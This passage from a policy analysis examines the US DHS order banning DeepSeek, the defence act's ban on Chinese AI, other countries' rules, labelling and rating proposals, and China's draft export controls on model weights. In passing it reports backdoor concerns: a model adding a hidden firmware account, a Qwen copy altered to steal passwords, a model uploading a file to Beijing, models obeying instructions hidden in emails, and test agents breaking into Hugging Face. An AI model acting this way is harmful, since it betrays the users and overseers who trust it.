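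These objections all concern the service. The passage quoted in ITPro's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* limits the complaint about accounts to "DeepSeek-hosted instances of their models". CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* points out that some of the privacy concerns could also apply to American chatbots. DeepSeek differs from them because the Chinese state has power over the company.

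Only two of the published reasons could apply to a copy of the model running offline. One, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, is that the models could produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content, which is true of every language model to some degree. The other is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The DHS supported this with research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* attributes the research to the security company NowSecure. A badly written app can expose what its users type, but its flaws, like the script on the login page, are not evidence about the model's weights.

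The order required agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products immediately. They also had to remove the ones they had, with no phase-out period, unless they obtained an exception. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026), an agency seeking an exception had 60 days from the order to name the product, explain why it needed the exception, such as for a mission-critical function, and propose other ways to reduce the risk. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, decides each request. DHS will review the order within a year and annually after that.

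The 60-day period that began on 24 July ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. This may not have been a problem for the agencies, since the order was addressed to them, but a supplier that first learned of it in October was apparently too late for its customer to apply.

Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that companies with the relevant clause in their government contracts must also make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they or their subcontractors supplied or used DeepSeek products in that work. They must report anything they find within three business days.

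### Downloaded weights and code that DeepSeek wrote

The order's wording covers cases that most of its reasons do not. It applies to "information technology products and services developed by" DeepSeek, and any ordinary reading of that phrase includes open weights, even on a server with no internet connection. The clauses that Wiley quotes make no exception for copies an agency runs itself. Locally run weights therefore seem to be banned, although the DHS could settle the matter with a sentence, as Cohere asked governments to do after its Qwen test.

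The rules are less clear about other companies' products that use DeepSeek. The clause on new purchases covers DeepSeek, its affiliates "and their products", while the clause on removal also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Read literally, the removal clause requires an agency to delete an outside company's tool that runs on DeepSeek, but the purchasing clause does not mention such tools. The DHS is unlikely to have wanted agencies to buy software that they would then have to delete, so the gap looks like loose drafting.

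The phrase "developed using" is harder to interpret. According to CNews' *Власти США запретили сами себе ПО, созданное с помощью DeepSeek* (2026), a Russian account of reporting by The Register, it could mean either a product that needs a DeepSeek model to work or any product containing code that a DeepSeek model wrote.

If the router maker had DeepSeek write part of a router's firmware and then sold that router to the Treasury, the router would be allowed under the first reading because it contains no model. Under the second, the Treasury would have to remove it, even if a developer had checked every line of the code.

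The second reading addresses the fear of a backdoor more directly, since a model that adds the "service0417" account does its damage through the firmware. But nobody could enforce that reading reliably, because code doesn't show which model wrote it. The router maker may know which tools it gave its own engineers, but not what a subcontractor's employee copied from a browser window two years ago. Customers of services such as OpenRouter, which pass a request to one of many models, may not know which model answered.

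Gabrielle Hempel, a strategist at the security company Exabeam, told ITPro that the breadth of the language raised "significant questions about software provenance". Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security and was otherwise critical, accepted that there were good reasons to keep DeepSeek's app and servers away from government systems. The evidence the DHS published seems to justify that restriction but no more. A ban on the model weights would need a different argument, that no test can rule out a backdoor in them.

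That argument would apply equally to other Chinese models, but the order names only DeepSeek. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen, the model that tried to upload a file to Beijing, would comply with the order. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of copying American models on an industrial scale by training on those models' answers.

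### The defence act and two stalled bills

The Pentagon works under a wider rule. Section 1532 of the annual defence authorisation act for 2026 bars it from using or acquiring AI from DeepSeek or its backer, the Chinese hedge fund High Flyer. The ban also covers AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea more generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that the ban includes systems under those countries' influence or control, and that contractors may not use them either. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers case by case, for instance for scientific research.

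On this reading, the provision also excludes Qwen, because Alibaba is a Chinese company. The law firm Freshfields considers DeepSeek and High Flyer the main targets, but warns contractors that they will have to check the origins and ownership of any AI they use. It compares the provision with the ban on Huawei equipment in the defence act for 2019. The ownership rule avoids an oddity of the DHS order, which does not cover DeepSeek's Chinese competitors, but contractors have to do more work to apply it. A model's name may not show its origin if an American company has fine-tuned Chinese weights and renamed the result.

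The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, and the Director of National Intelligence have also issued orders against DeepSeek under the supply chain law. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that neither gives reasons and that the civilian order is broader because it includes products developed using DeepSeek. The Pentagon, however, has the wider rule on suppliers.

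The Gottheimer and LaHood bill has not advanced since February 2025, and the DHS order has done much of what it proposed. A bill from Senator Josh Hawley goes much further. It would prohibit importing AI technology and intellectual property from China, with severe penalties, and would also affect private users. Depending on how a court interpreted "import", a student who downloaded DeepSeek's weights could be breaking the law. Hawley's bill would come closest to a general American ban on Chinese open weights, but it has not become law either.

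### Rules in other countries

Most other governments have restricted access to the service. In February 2025, South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers over concerns about data collection and leaks, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot for everyone on privacy grounds after finding DeepSeek's answers to its questions about personal data handling "totally insufficient", according to TechRadar's *More US government departments ban controversial AI model DeepSeek*.

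Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies* (2026) lists Belgium and Taiwan among the governments that prohibit officials from using DeepSeek, and Canada, the Czech Republic, India and the Netherlands among those that restrict it.

| Measure | DeepSeek's app or website | Weights run locally | Other companies' products |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order (July 2026) | Barred | Apparently barred | Barred if "developed using DeepSeek implementations" |
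| US defence act, section 1532 | Barred | Apparently barred | Contractors may not use the listed AI |
| Hawley's bill (not law) | Probably barred | Probably barred | Unclear |
| South Korean ministries (February 2025) | Blocked on government computers | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Italy's data protection authority | Blocked | Not addressed | Not addressed |

The narrower rules have better evidence behind them. Nobody disputes that DeepSeek's service sends users' questions to China, and a privacy regulator can act on that without taking a view on backdoors. China's foreign ministry does not distinguish between narrower and broader rules. TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems* reports that the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, responded to the DHS order by accusing Washington of "over-generalization of national security".

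### Block, label or rate

Booz Allen, the contractor whose tests found more flaws in code for American customers, wants a default block on Chinese models in government and critical infrastructure. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the model. A default block is reasonable for a model that runs a substation, where a single hidden trigger could do great harm and a scan can't rule one out. The case for blocking a model that sorts old reports on an isolated server is much weaker. Booz Allen's results don't settle whether a default block is justified, because insecure code is a reason to review any model's code, whoever made the model.

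The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that dependence on Chinese models is a concern even if none of them contains a backdoor. A company that builds its products around one family of models adapts its software, tests and staff habits to that family, so switching gets more expensive each year. Open weights reduce the problem, because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever Beijing or the developer decides. But the company would lose access to new versions if it were cut off, and AI is advancing so quickly that an old model would soon put it at a disadvantage.

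Ryan Fedasiuk, an American analyst of Chinese technology policy, argues for labelling. A label would inform the buyer, which neither a scan nor a sandbox can do. A power company can't decide whether to trust a Chinese model in its maintenance software if the vendor doesn't disclose it. Labels also cost little and leave the decision with the buyer. But a label that said only "contains a Chinese model" would treat an untouched download from DeepSeek and a heavily retrained American derivative alike, and buyers could easily read it as a finding that something was wrong.

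Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at UNSW Canberra in Australia, proposes rating AI models. A rating could carry more information than a label, and an American model could score badly. Testers can already measure much of what a rating might include, such as how often a model writes insecure code or obeys instructions hidden in an email. But a model with a well-hidden backdoor, the flaw governments care about most, would score the same as a clean one, so a high rating might reassure buyers more than it should. A rating would need to state that it does not cover hidden backdoors.

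Labels and ratings look like better general rules than a ban, which makes most sense for the few uses where one failure would be disastrous. Policymakers weighing any of the three proposals have to consider an August 2026 report by Rest of World, a news site that covers technology outside the West, that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model.

The finding still seems to hold in late November, at least for backdoors planted by a model's maker. Cohere's October report came closest to changing it, but Check Point's replays made a training habit the more likely explanation. The Qwen model trained to steal passwords was a copy that Chaos Labs had altered itself. The possible exception is the claim that text planted by Pliny the Liberator gave DeepSeek-R1 a backdoor in 2025. No one has independently confirmed this yet, and if it is true, DeepSeek would be the victim.

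### Hugging Face's Chinese defender

A ban would also have drawbacks, as an attack in July 2026 suggests. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the American model-sharing site. Hugging Face defended itself with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, another of the six companies in the September accusation.

Open-weight models suit this kind of work because a company under attack can run one locally and analyse its logs, which contain passwords, customer names and details of its weak points, without sending them to anyone. The company also doesn't depend on another firm's servers or on that firm's rules about which security questions its model may answer.

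No American rule in force would have stopped Hugging Face, a private company, from using a Chinese model. Hawley's bill probably would have, and a default block for critical infrastructure might have if the government counted such a site as critical infrastructure. Another model might have worked as well, and Hugging Face was better equipped than most companies to run a Chinese one safely. But the incident does show that a ban can take a useful tool from defenders, while attackers are unlikely to obey it.

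### China's draft export controls

Beijing may restrict access to Chinese weights before Washington does. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry published 40 proposed additions to its list of export-controlled technologies, several of them concerning AI, and allowed a month for comments. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, analysed the draft. Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large AI model, including its weights, if the model passes any one of three thresholds:

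- training took at least 10^26 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers);
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- its capability is "globally leading".

No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the first threshold, and the largest are at about a fifth of it. The reason is partly a shortage of chips and partly design. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their weights for each token, which saves computation. A common rule of thumb is

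training operations ≈ 6 × weights used per token × training tokens.

Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B has 2.4 trillion weights and, as its name indicates, uses 95 billion for each token. By this formula, it would need about 175 trillion tokens of training to reach 10^26 operations. If it used all its weights for every token, it would need about 7 trillion.

The second threshold, 2 trillion weights, covers such models. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above it: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen. DeepSeek has none, but its largest models have near or above 1 trillion weights, so its next release could exceed the threshold. A company could also limit a model to 1.9 trillion weights to stay below it.

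The third threshold is the vaguest. A model counts as globally leading if it ranks in the world's top ten in public evaluations for overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or the number of requests it handles. The draft does not specify a ranking body, and rankings often disagree. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model in Cohere's test, has only a sixteenth of the weights needed for the second threshold, but a small, cheap model could still meet the third if it handles enough requests to rank in the top ten.

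The draft exempts technology that is already public, so the weights people can download today would stay available. That gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

One part of the rules, a registration requirement, already applies. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register any export of the listed technologies in advance, including exports that had begun but were not complete. Registration covers licensing technology abroad, and an open-weight release normally comes with a licence that lets anyone in the world use it. The form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. Exporters must also give the recipient, the user and the purpose, which a company that posts weights on a public site can't know. The ministry would therefore have to approve such a release for the whole world or refuse it.

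If it often refused, Chinese companies could still sell access to their best models as a hosted service. That would be worse for foreign customers, because they could no longer keep their questions private, scan the weights or run the model in their own sandbox.
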